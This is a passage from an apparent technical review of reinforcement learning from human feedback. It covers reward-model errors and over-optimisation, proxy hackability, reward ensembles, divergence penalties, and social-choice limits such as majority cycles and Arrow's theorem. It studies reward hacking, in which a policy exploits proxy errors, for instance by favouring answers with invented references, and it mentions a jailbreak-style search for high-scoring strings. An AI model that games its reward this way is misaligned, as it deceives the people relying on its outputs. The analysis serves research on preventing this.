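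*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which reinforcement learning rewarded only complete, correct results. A model that had first learned the correct derivation from examples reached about 85% exact matches, while the unmodified base model stalled near 10%.

Rewarding partial progress can also get around the problem. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies answers of N tokens. If the base model already gives the correct answer with probability α, the number of reward queries needed for training grows only as 1/α. If the base model does no better than guessing, training with a reward for the final answer alone may require a number of queries exponential in N. With a reward that checks each token, the number grows linearly in N in this setting. For an answer of 20 tokens with ten choices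 each, guessing the whole answer at once would take about 10²⁰ attempts, while guessing one token at a time and checking each before moving on would take only about 200 guesses.

### Does post-training add abilities or select among them?

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where researchers measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models catch up with their trained versions when k is large. This suggests training mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in one small-scale project, first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points and best-of-64 accuracy fell by about three. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments that varied the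 pretraining data, in which reinforcement learning tended to amplify patterns those data had already produced.

Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can add new behaviour. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites theoretical work on parity, deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones, in which reinforcement learning succeeds where next-token training alone would be too resource-intensive to be practical. It also cites improvements in pass@k in domains that pretraining had covered poorly. About a third of the studies in that survey report such improvements. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved, and suggests that training improves selection among existing behaviours where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

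Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. If a base model solves a problem one time in 1,000, it has a 99.3% chance of solving it at least once in 5,000 attempts (its pass@5,000). Training that raises its success rate to 90% adds almost nothing by that measure, although a user who asks once would notice a large change. A high pass@k can also come from luck. Random guessing has a pass@1,000 of 63% on a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

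Fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that looks new by selecting among small steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, which few experiments would detect. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time, with a KL divergence of 9.9 nats from the base model. With a reward only for finishing the task, the model would almost never get a first success to learn from, but with a reward for each step, it would have successes to learn from at the start.

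## What happens when the learned reward is wrong?

Training uses a proxy reward, r + e, where r is the true reward and e(x, y) is the proxy's error on response y to prompt x. Errors come from scarce data, careless labelling and disagreement between people, which a single score may be unable to express. They do harm when they favour some responses to a prompt over others. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels out of the optimal policy.

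### How the optimal policy magnifies errors

Let π_true and π_proxy be the optimal policies for the true reward and for the proxy, with the same λ. Putting r + e into the formula for the optimum gives

π_proxy(y|x) = π_true(y|x) · v, where v = exp(e/λ) / E_true[exp(e/λ)]

Training on the proxy therefore has the same result as training on the true reward and then multiplying each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived the resulting loss of true reward from their covariance formula for the reward gain. Its simplest form is

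E_true[r] − E_proxy[r] = −Cov_true(r, v)

where the covariance is taken over the responses of π_true. The loss is positive if the responses that the proxy overrates tend to be worse than the others.

Take the earlier base model, which gives a good answer (reward 1) 10% of the time and a poor one (reward 0) otherwise. Suppose the proxy is right about everything except one kind of poor answer, perhaps one with invented references. These answers make up 1% of the base model's output, and the proxy gives them 1.5. Among random pairs in which one answer is truly better, the proxy still picks the right one 99% of the time. The results of training are:

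| λ | Good answers, trained on the true reward | Good answers, trained on the proxy | Overrated answers, trained on the proxy | KL divergence of the proxy-trained policy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no training | 10% | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 4% | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 40% | 11% | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 53% | 39% | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 6% | 94% | 4.22 |

The error of 1.5 multiplies the odds of an overrated answer by 20 at λ = 0.5, by 403 at λ = 0.25 and by 3.3 million at λ = 0.1. As λ falls, the share of good answers rises at first because the base model gives them ten times as often as the overrated ones. It peaks at about 54% and then falls below its starting level.

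The loss from training on a wrong reward depends on both the factor v and how the errors relate to the true reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the impact of a wrong reward grows exponentially as λ falls, which is true of v but not necessarily of the loss. For example, if the proxy is twice the true reward, the errors are large, but training on it is the same as halving λ, so the true reward goes up.

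If the error e is statistically independent of the true reward r under the base model, the loss in true reward is zero, as long as the averages of exp(r/λ) and exp(e/λ) are finite. This is because the weight exp((r + e)/λ) splits into two factors, and the factor containing e does not affect the distribution of r. The error still increases the policy's KL divergence from the base model. If r and e are both normal with the same standard deviation, the policy needs twice the KL divergence to reach the same true reward. With a fixed KL budget, it obtains 71% of the gain that the correct reward would give.

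### Rare errors of enormous size

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when the error in the learned reward, or proxy reward, is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. They proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the base model below ε. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy has almost no more true reward than the base model.

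To see how this works, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², for t of at least 1. Errors above one million then have a probability of 10⁻¹² under the base model. Let a new policy give them a probability of 0.001 and leave the relative frequencies of all other responses unchanged. The cost is approximately

0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) = 0.001 × 20.7 ≈ 0.02 nats

Each of these errors exceeds one million, so the average proxy reward rises by at least 1,000. If the policy scales up all errors above one million evenly, the rise is about 2,000, because those errors average two million. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, its average changes by at most 0.001. The policy can get the same rise in proxy reward with a smaller KL divergence, 0.00003 nats, by putting a probability of one in a million on errors above one billion.

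If the reward error has an exponential tail, a small limit on KL divergence from the original policy also limits how much the average error can rise. Suppose the chance of an error above t is e^(−t). Moving a probability of 0.001 onto errors above one million then requires a divergence of about 1,000 nats, and no policy within 0.02 nats of the original can raise the average error by more than about 0.21. In general, the required divergence is roughly the probability moved times the logarithm of the inverse of the target's original probability. For heavy tails, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, while the probability needed to raise the average error by a fixed amount shrinks as 1/t, so the required divergence approaches zero as t grows.

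The theorem shows that bad policies exist near the base model, but it doesn't show that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the usual objective has no optimal policy at any λ, because Z(x) is infinite and the objective has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome then depends on the course of training, and that a policy that moves far from the base model might still gain true reward. They expect catastrophe in some common setups, such as training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. They argue informally that once the proxy reward is large, making rare exploits more extreme raises it more than improving ordinary answers does, and doesn't require more KL divergence.

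A developer can rule out the catastrophe by using a bounded reward, but that may introduce a different error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a capped reward would give the agent no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

Their positive result is that with light-tailed errors, and a true reward with no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as λ approaches zero. The printed theorem leaves out the condition that error and true reward are independent, although the paper's discussion says the result needs it. Given independence, the result follows from the splitting of the weight into two factors, if the tails are light enough for an optimal policy to exist at every λ. (With an exponential tail it exists only above a certain λ.)

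The same contrast appears without a KL penalty. Suppose a system picks at random among responses whose proxy reward exceeds a cutoff, and the proxy's error is independent of the true reward. If the error has a much heavier tail than the true reward, a very high proxy reward is far more likely to come from an extreme error than from an unusually good response. Raising the cutoff therefore eventually selects only for error, and the average true reward returns to the base model's. If the error's tail is light enough, the average true reward keeps rising with the cutoff.

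### The tails of actual reward models

The true reward isn't observable, so Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the proxy reward. A light-tailed proxy reward suggests light-tailed errors, though it doesn't strictly imply them. They examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens from Llama 7B-chat.

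The Pythia model's scores on random strings were close to normally distributed, as were Starling's scores on the Llama responses. Starling's scores on random strings had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the tests were inconclusive about whether the distribution was formally heavy-tailed. The result on the Llama responses matters more because nobody would use a random token generator as a base model.

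Sampling reveals little about rare responses. An exploit that the base model produces once in a million responses has less than a 2% chance of appearing among 16,000. The team therefore also searched for high-scoring strings with an algorithm designed to find jailbreaks, which changes tokens step by step to raise the score. The highest-scoring string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own responses, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.4 nats from the base model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. This exploit is therefore far from the catastrophic kind.

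These results are evidence for light tails, but they come from two fairly small models, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings. A reward model with a limited input length also has a maximum score, so its rewards can be heavy-tailed only over some range.

### Is the error independent of the true reward?

If errors in the learned reward were light-tailed and independent of answer quality, a stronger optimiser would always help. In the earlier table they are not independent, because the reward overrates only poor answers. Such dependence is arguably typical, since an answer with invented references can look better than an honest one partly because it is wrong.

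It isn't enough for the errors to average out. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and it is zero otherwise. The proxy is therefore unbiased for responses of every quality. Among responses with a proxy reward above 5, the average true reward is 0.36, compared with 1.16 if the error had the same variance everywhere and were independent. With independent errors the average grows without limit as the cutoff rises, but here it doesn't, because almost every response above a high cutoff is a mediocre one with a large error. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is in fact 1, since the selected responses crowd towards the upper end of the noisy range, but the conclusion stands.)

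### Over-optimisation curves

Experiments had already shown that true reward can fall during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the effect measurable by replacing human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, whose scores counted as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

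Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gain in gold reward followed

best-of-N: d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The first term is the familiar square-root growth, and the second is the damage from over-optimisation. For best-of-N with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats, and returns to zero at 25 nats. The team chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats.

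Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the labels only slightly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Independent, normally distributed error can't explain the observed fall in true reward as the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues show that if the true reward r and an independent error e are both normal, the true reward rises by Var(r)/(Var(r) + Var(e)) for each unit the proxy rises. It therefore rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall to dependence between error and true reward, although they note that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

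The KL penalty protected only by limiting how far the policy moved. At a given KL divergence, a policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy reward than one trained without it, but the same gold reward. The penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better in place of a gold reward. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not remove over-optimisation.

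### How much reward can a given amount of data support?

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, every possible response has an independent reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no policy can gain more than

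σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K term is the square-root bound from the case of a correct reward. The other term, the data limit, comes from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest. Even if the rewards of k responses were known exactly, picking the best would gain no more than about σ√(2 log k) on average. For p = 1, the data limit is 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%. The limit holds even if every label is correct, and Aouad and colleagues construct data sets and proxies that come within a constant factor of it.

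They recommend a KL budget of about log(pM), because a larger one brings little benefit and risks over-optimisation. Within their model, though, the risk comes from using a poor proxy. If the proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons, its average over any policy's responses equals the average true reward, so optimising it can't lower the average true reward. On this view, the declines that Gao and colleagues measured occurred because the trained reward models were too confident about responses unlike those in their data.

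The model unrealistically assumes that rewards are independent, whereas actual reward models generalise from one response to similar ones. The experiments nevertheless fit the predicted form. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The team recorded the peak gold reward of best-of-N for N up to 8,192 as the number of comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

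The evidence for the square root is weaker, because a curve in log M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, the log M curve fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, but tests on the two larger proxies favoured √(log M), at least with noiseless labels. With either curve, the returns to more data diminished sharply over this range.

### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

A proxy would be safe if raising it could never lower the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls such a proxy unhackable. Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies that they rank in opposite orders. The paper's main theorem is that if the set includes all small variations of some policy, an unhackable pair must rank all policies in the set identically, unless one of the rewards is constant across the set.

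A proxy reward can rank every response correctly and still give a higher score to the worse of two policies, because a policy's average reward is linear in its probabilities. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and proxy rewards of 0, 1.5 and 2. A policy that gives A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time averages 1.2 under both rewards. A policy that always gives B has a lower true reward, 1, but a higher proxy reward, 1.5. To avoid every such reversal for a single prompt, a non-constant proxy must equal the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This is still required if we compare only policies with nearly optimal proxy reward, because that set still allows small changes to the probabilities in every direction.

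Unhackable proxies are easier to find when the set of policies is finite. In an example by Skalse and colleagues, a robot either cleans or doesn't clean each of three rooms, all equally valuable. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. They claimed that an unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists for a finite set containing at least two distinct policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) don't all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any proxy that isn't constant must either agree with a true preference between them or reverse it.

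Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts any reversal, however small, even between policies that training would never reach. A proxy with independent, light-tailed errors is hackable by this definition, although the true reward rises steadily as λ falls. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines a proxy as hackable if it correlates with the true reward on the base model's behaviour, but a policy that is optimal for the proxy earns less true reward than the base model. The proxy in the earlier table meets both conditions, since its correlation with the true reward is 0.89 and the policy with the highest proxy reward gives only overrated answers.

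### Averaging several reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare a language model trained on the average of n reward models with one trained on the true reward, and prove that the difference in true reward between them is at most proportional to 1/√n. The reward models must be independent draws from the same training process, with bounded scores and errors that average to zero for every response. The proof shows that the difference is at most a constant times the typical error of the averaged score, which falls as 1/√n because the individual errors are independent.

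The constant can be very large. For scores between −1 and 1, it contains the factor e^(2/λ)/λ. If the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.3 and each model's typical error is 0.5, guaranteeing a difference below 0.1 takes about 120 models at λ = 1 and about 27,000 at λ = 0.5. These are worst-case figures, so far fewer may be enough in practice.

The condition that errors average to zero matters more. Suppose only one reward model in ten makes the error in the earlier table. The average over many models then gives the overrated answers 0.15 instead of 1.5, and at λ = 0.1 the policy gives a good answer 99.96% of the time. If every model makes the same error, averaging changes nothing. Models trained on the same labels are likely to share some errors, such as overrating long answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite experiments by Coste and colleagues, in which ensembles of reward models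 reduced reward hacking, and by Eisenstein and colleagues, who concluded that ensembles reduce it but do not eliminate it.

### A stricter penalty

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes chi-squared preference optimisation for methods such as DPO. The chi-squared divergence is the average of π/π_base over the policy's responses, minus 1. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it can stay small even when the policy makes rare responses far more likely. The policy that exploited errors above one million has a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats from the base model, but a chi-squared divergence of one million.

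Limiting a policy's chi-squared divergence from the base model limits how much the policy can raise the average proxy reward. For any policy π, the rise is the covariance under the base model between the proxy reward and π/π_base, so it is at most the proxy's standard deviation under the base model times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ for t ≥ 1, the errors are heavy-tailed but have a standard deviation of 0.87. A policy with a chi-squared divergence of 0.02 can then raise the average error by at most 0.12, whereas limiting the KL divergence to 0.02 nats does not bound the increase. The chi-squared bound requires a finite standard deviation, so it does not apply to errors with a 1/t² tail.

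A chi-squared penalty limits rare good answers as strictly as rare exploits. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to one half produces a KL divergence of 6.2 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 250,000. No penalty that compares the policy only with the base model can distinguish an overrated answer from an equally rare good one. Such a penalty helps most when good answers are common and exploits are rare.

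### Feedback on the strength of preference

Monteiro Paes and colleagues trace part of the error to which responses labellers compare. If labellers compare helpful answers only with helpful answers, and refusals only with refusals, a reward model can add any number to the scores of all the helpful answers and subtract it from the scores of all the refusals without changing its training loss. For example, if a refusal is worth 1 and a harmful answer 0, adding 1 to the answer's score and subtracting 1 from the refusal's reverses the two. With λ = 0.5 and a base model that is equally likely to give either response, the policy then refuses 12% of the time instead of 88%.

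They propose recording how strongly labellers prefer one response, to set the scale of the proxy. This would help where all labellers make the same choice, because a unanimous comparison doesn't show how much better the winner is. But it wouldn't solve the problem in their own example if labellers still compared answers only within each group, since the gap between the groups would remain unmeasured. Measuring it requires either comparisons across the groups or cardinal feedback, which rates each response on a common scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, ordinary comparisons across the groups would be enough, because the size of the gap could be estimated from how often refusals win.

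## Can one reward score represent many people's preferences?

A proxy reward can be wrong only if there is a true reward to compare it with. When people want different things from a model, there may be no such reward, even if every labeller is consistent and records each preference accurately.

### A majority cycle

Suppose three people rank three responses to the same prompt:

| | First | Second | Third |
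| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a preference cycle like the one described earlier, which no reward function can reproduce. In social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, this is called Condorcet's paradox. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these preferences gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF leaves the base model unchanged.

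*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward as capturing a group's preferences if r(y) > r(y′) whenever more than half of the group prefers y to y′. This weak requirement ignores the size of the majority, so a reward can meet it even where the Bradley-Terry model fits badly. The paper proves that, if no pair is tied, such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, some response beats all the others, so one can give it the top score, set it aside and repeat with the rest. Checking for cycles of three is enough, because any longer cycle implies one. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do.

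They also prove that if at least three labellers independently rank all n responses, a cycle becomes almost certain as n grows. In the simplest model, called impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely. In the more general Luce model, each response has a positive weight, and a labeller builds a ranking from the top down, choosing among the remaining responses with probability proportional to weight. If the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, the chance of no cycle shrinks exponentially with n.

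Majority preferences are more likely to contain a cycle when there are more responses to compare. If three labellers each rank the responses independently and uniformly at random (an assumption called impartial culture), any given three responses form a cycle with probability 12/216, or about 5.6%. Thirty responses can be split into ten groups of three with no overlap, and cycles occur independently across these groups. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least about 44%. For 300 responses, it is at least about 99.7%.

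But in the Luce model these cycles come from having only a few labellers. A random labeller ranks y above y′ with probability w/(w + w′), where w and w′ are the weights of the two responses. This is the Bradley-Terry model with reward log w, so a reward function represents the population's preferences exactly, even when a panel's majorities are cyclic. For three responses with weights 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three has a cycle 2.5% of the time and a panel of 101 almost never does. A developer who wants to serve the whole population has no reason to reproduce majorities that arise by chance in a small panel.

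A cycle in the population itself requires a different pattern of disagreement, such as three groups of equal size with the rankings in the table. The theorem gives no reason to expect that pattern.

### How common are real cycles?

*Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) finds that majority preferences among three responses form a cycle with probability 1/16, if every division of a large population among the six possible rankings is equally likely. Liu and colleagues found about 6% by simulation. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that cycles become much more likely when all the pairwise votes are nearly tied. But when a vote is nearly tied, a score that contradicts the majority goes against only slightly more people's preferences than one that agrees with it.

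Actual votes usually have a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other by majority in head-to-head comparisons. *BallotRank* (2026) found one in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, but in only 74% of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86% of the elections had one, and another 8% had an option that tied with at least one other but lost to none. The remaining 6% must contain a cycle of majority preferences. That share was 35% for rankings of cities.

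These figures understate the number of cycles, because the remaining options can form a cycle even when one option beats all the others. Language models can also write far more responses than any ballot has candidates, but many of those responses are nearly equivalent, so cycles among them would matter little.

Preference data for language models offer little direct evidence about majority cycles, partly because developers may remove cycles before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that treats cycles as inconsistent labels and corrects or down-weights them before fitting a Bradley-Terry model. This is sensible if the cycles come from careless labelling, but it would also erase a genuine majority cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tests models that can represent cycles, but its experiments use artificial ones. The researchers took responses rated separately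 on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and judged each pair in a cycle on a different quality.

### Arrow's and Sen's theorems

Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies two classic theorems to RLHF to argue that the other ways have faults too. In one of Mishra's examples, 30% of labellers rank three responses X, Y, Z, 45% rank them Y, Z, X, and 25% rank them Z, X, Y. Counting first choices selects Y. Eliminating Z, which has the fewest first choices, and transferring its votes selects X by 55% to 45%. (Mishra's text reverses the two results.)

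Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn any combination of individual rankings into one group ranking. It considers four conditions:

- Pareto: if everyone prefers y to y′, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of y and y′ depends only on how people rank those two.
- Transitivity: if the group ranks y above y′ and y′ above y″, it ranks y above y″.
- No dictator: no single person's strict preferences always prevail.

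With three or more responses, no voting rule meets all four conditions. Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule can align a model democratically, and recommends that developers disclose the rule they use. The theorem supports the recommendation better than the conclusion, because many rules remain, each of which gives up at least one condition, and a developer has to choose among them.

It is debatable whether preference fine-tuning should meet all the conditions. Bradley-Terry fitting violates only independence, and this is a strength if people do share a single standard, because comparisons with a third response then help show which of two responses is better. A rule that ignored those comparisons would waste data.

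The theorem also assumes that rankings are the only input. If labellers rated each response on a common scale, a developer could rank responses by average rating. This ranking respects unanimity, is transitive and has no dictator, and the order of two responses depends only on their own ratings. However, it is hard to make one person's rating of 7 mean the same as another's.

Finally, instead of following a fixed group ranking, a language model could pick a labeller at random for each answer and give that person's favourite response. It would then never give a response that everyone likes less than some other, and nobody would be a dictator. The chance that the chosen person prefers y to y′ depends only on people's views of those two. However, a response that 99% of people detest would appear 1% of the time if it is the favourite of the remaining 1%.

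Sen's theorem drops transitivity and independence and adds minimal liberalism, the condition that at least two people each have the final say over some pair of options that concerns only that person. No rule can guarantee both this and the Pareto condition. In Sen's original example, a prude and a second person have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between them. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let her read it. She would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it herself than have nobody read it. The prude's right over his own reading rules out "the prude reads it", and her right rules out "nobody reads it". The Pareto condition rules out "she reads it", because both prefer that the prude does.

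Mishra adapts this to two labellers and three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). One labeller ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other 2, 3, 1. Mishra lets the second labeller decide between 2 and 3, and requires 3 to rank above 1. But both labellers already prefer 3 to 1, so the model can answer 2 without violating either requirement, and the example contains no contradiction.

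Mishra also claims that any model trained by RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, but Sen's theorem shows only that some combinations of preferences cause a conflict. In the example about the book, the conflict arises because each person cares about what the other reads. A chatbot can give different users different answers, so users who care only about their own answers need not conflict.

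*Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues more directly that if groups have no acceptable answer in common, no policy that has to answer can satisfy them all. This is true, but the paper's stated assumption is only that two groups disagree about some answer, so the groups may still share an acceptable one. If one group accepts A and B while the other accepts B and C, a model can satisfy both by always answering B.

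### What Bradley-Terry fitting does with disagreement

RLHF does use a definite voting rule, although nobody chose it as one. Take a single prompt, and let D(z) be the probability that response z appears as a candidate in a comparison. Suppose the true preference rates P(y ≻ z) are available and the reward model can give every response its own score. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero, which gives

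Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) P(y ≻ z)

where both sums run over all candidates z. The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, the average rate at which it wins against a random candidate. The left-hand side is an increasing function of r(y), and it is the same function for every response. A response therefore has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo's work on tournaments in 1929.

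The Borda rule can overrule a majority. In an example by Liu and colleagues, two labellers rank three responses A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 100% | 40% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 60% | 60% | – | 60% | 0 |
| B | 0% | – | 40% | 20% | −1.24 |

Most labellers prefer C to each of the other responses, but A has the highest reward. If the base model gives all three equally often and λ = 0.1, the optimal policy answers A 95% of the time, although 60% of the labellers prefer C to A. This isn't clearly a mistake, because every labeller ranks A first or second, while two of the five rank C last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities, and note the common complaint that it rewards bland answers over distinctive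 ones.

The result also depends on how often B appears, which is harder to defend. If a response compared with itself counts as a tie, A's Borda score exceeds C's by 0.5 D(B) − 0.1, so A outranks C only if B makes up more than a fifth of the candidates. The fit therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because changing B's share can reverse the ranking of A and C even when nobody's opinion of either changes.

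Developers often replace the individual votes on a pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the resulting ranking from Borda to Copeland, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. C then comes first in the example, but a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. The scores may also have no finite optimum, since each comparison is now completely one-sided.

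### Near-duplicate responses

Candidates usually come from a language model, which may write the same answer in many slightly different ways. Suppose the example has seven equally frequent candidates (three wordings of A, three of C and one of B) and people are indifferent between wordings of the same answer. B makes up a seventh of the candidates, so C's wordings have the highest reward. Adding a second wording of B raises its share to a quarter, and A's wordings overtake C's.

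Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues describe, call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very close to an existing one gives the two nearly equal rewards and hardly changes any other reward. Ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting is not robust in this sense. Procaccia and colleagues fix this by weighting each candidate response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate. Two paraphrases then roughly split the weight that one would have had. With a small penalty on large rewards, the weighted version is robust as long as similar responses have similar preference rates.

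The remedy requires a numerical measure of how similar two responses are. A measure based on wording might treat "take the tablets with alcohol" and "do not take the tablets with alcohol" as nearly identical, even though people would strongly prefer one to the other.

### Ranking a response below one that everyone likes less

If each response's score can be set independently, Bradley-Terry fitting always scores y above y′ when everyone prefers y to y′. Anyone who prefers y′ to some third response also prefers y to it, so y has the higher average win rate. But an actual reward model computes all its scores from one set of weights. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that the guarantee then fails for rewards that are linear in fixed features of the response, under a broad class of loss functions that includes the Bradley-Terry loss.

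*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simpler construction, from which the following example is adapted. Each response has a score for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two. Two thirds of the labellers care only about helpfulness and one third only about harmlessness. Each labeller compares every pair of responses.

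| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E′ | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.0004 |
| F | 3 | −4 | 0.52 |
| G | 4 | −6 | 0.87 |

Everyone prefers E′ to E, yet E′ has the lower reward. The fitted weights are −0.18 for helpfulness and −0.26 for harmlessness, so the reward falls as either quality increases. Every comparison among E, F and G trades helpfulness against harmlessness, and the fitted weights are the ones that best reproduce how the labellers split on those comparisons. The unanimous comparison between E and E′ hardly affects the fit because their features are so similar.

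A more flexible reward model would avoid this failure, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for networks with limited weights and one hidden layer of any fixed width. Their polynomial construction needs more candidates as the degree rises, from four for a linear reward to 112 for degree ten. The theorems show that failures are possible but don't establish that they are frequent in deployed reward models, which usually train their features along with the final layer.

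As a remedy, Ge and colleagues propose a different rule. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the response with the highest Copeland score that a linear reward can still place there, and it allows only rankings that respect unanimity. Such a ranking always exists in their model because each person's preferences are also linear. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a similar, implementable algorithm. On synthetic and real data, including data with cycles, it violated unanimity and majority preferences less often than a linear Bradley-Terry fit.

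Hollender and Kraiczy instead keep the usual kind of loss and change the data. They prove that linear rewards respect unanimity, under suitable assumptions, if the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction and all have the same length. For the Bradley-Terry loss the reason is short. Let t be the difference in reward between two responses and s the vote, +1 or −1. The loss can then be split as

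log(1 + e^(−st)) = log(2 cosh(t/2)) − st/2

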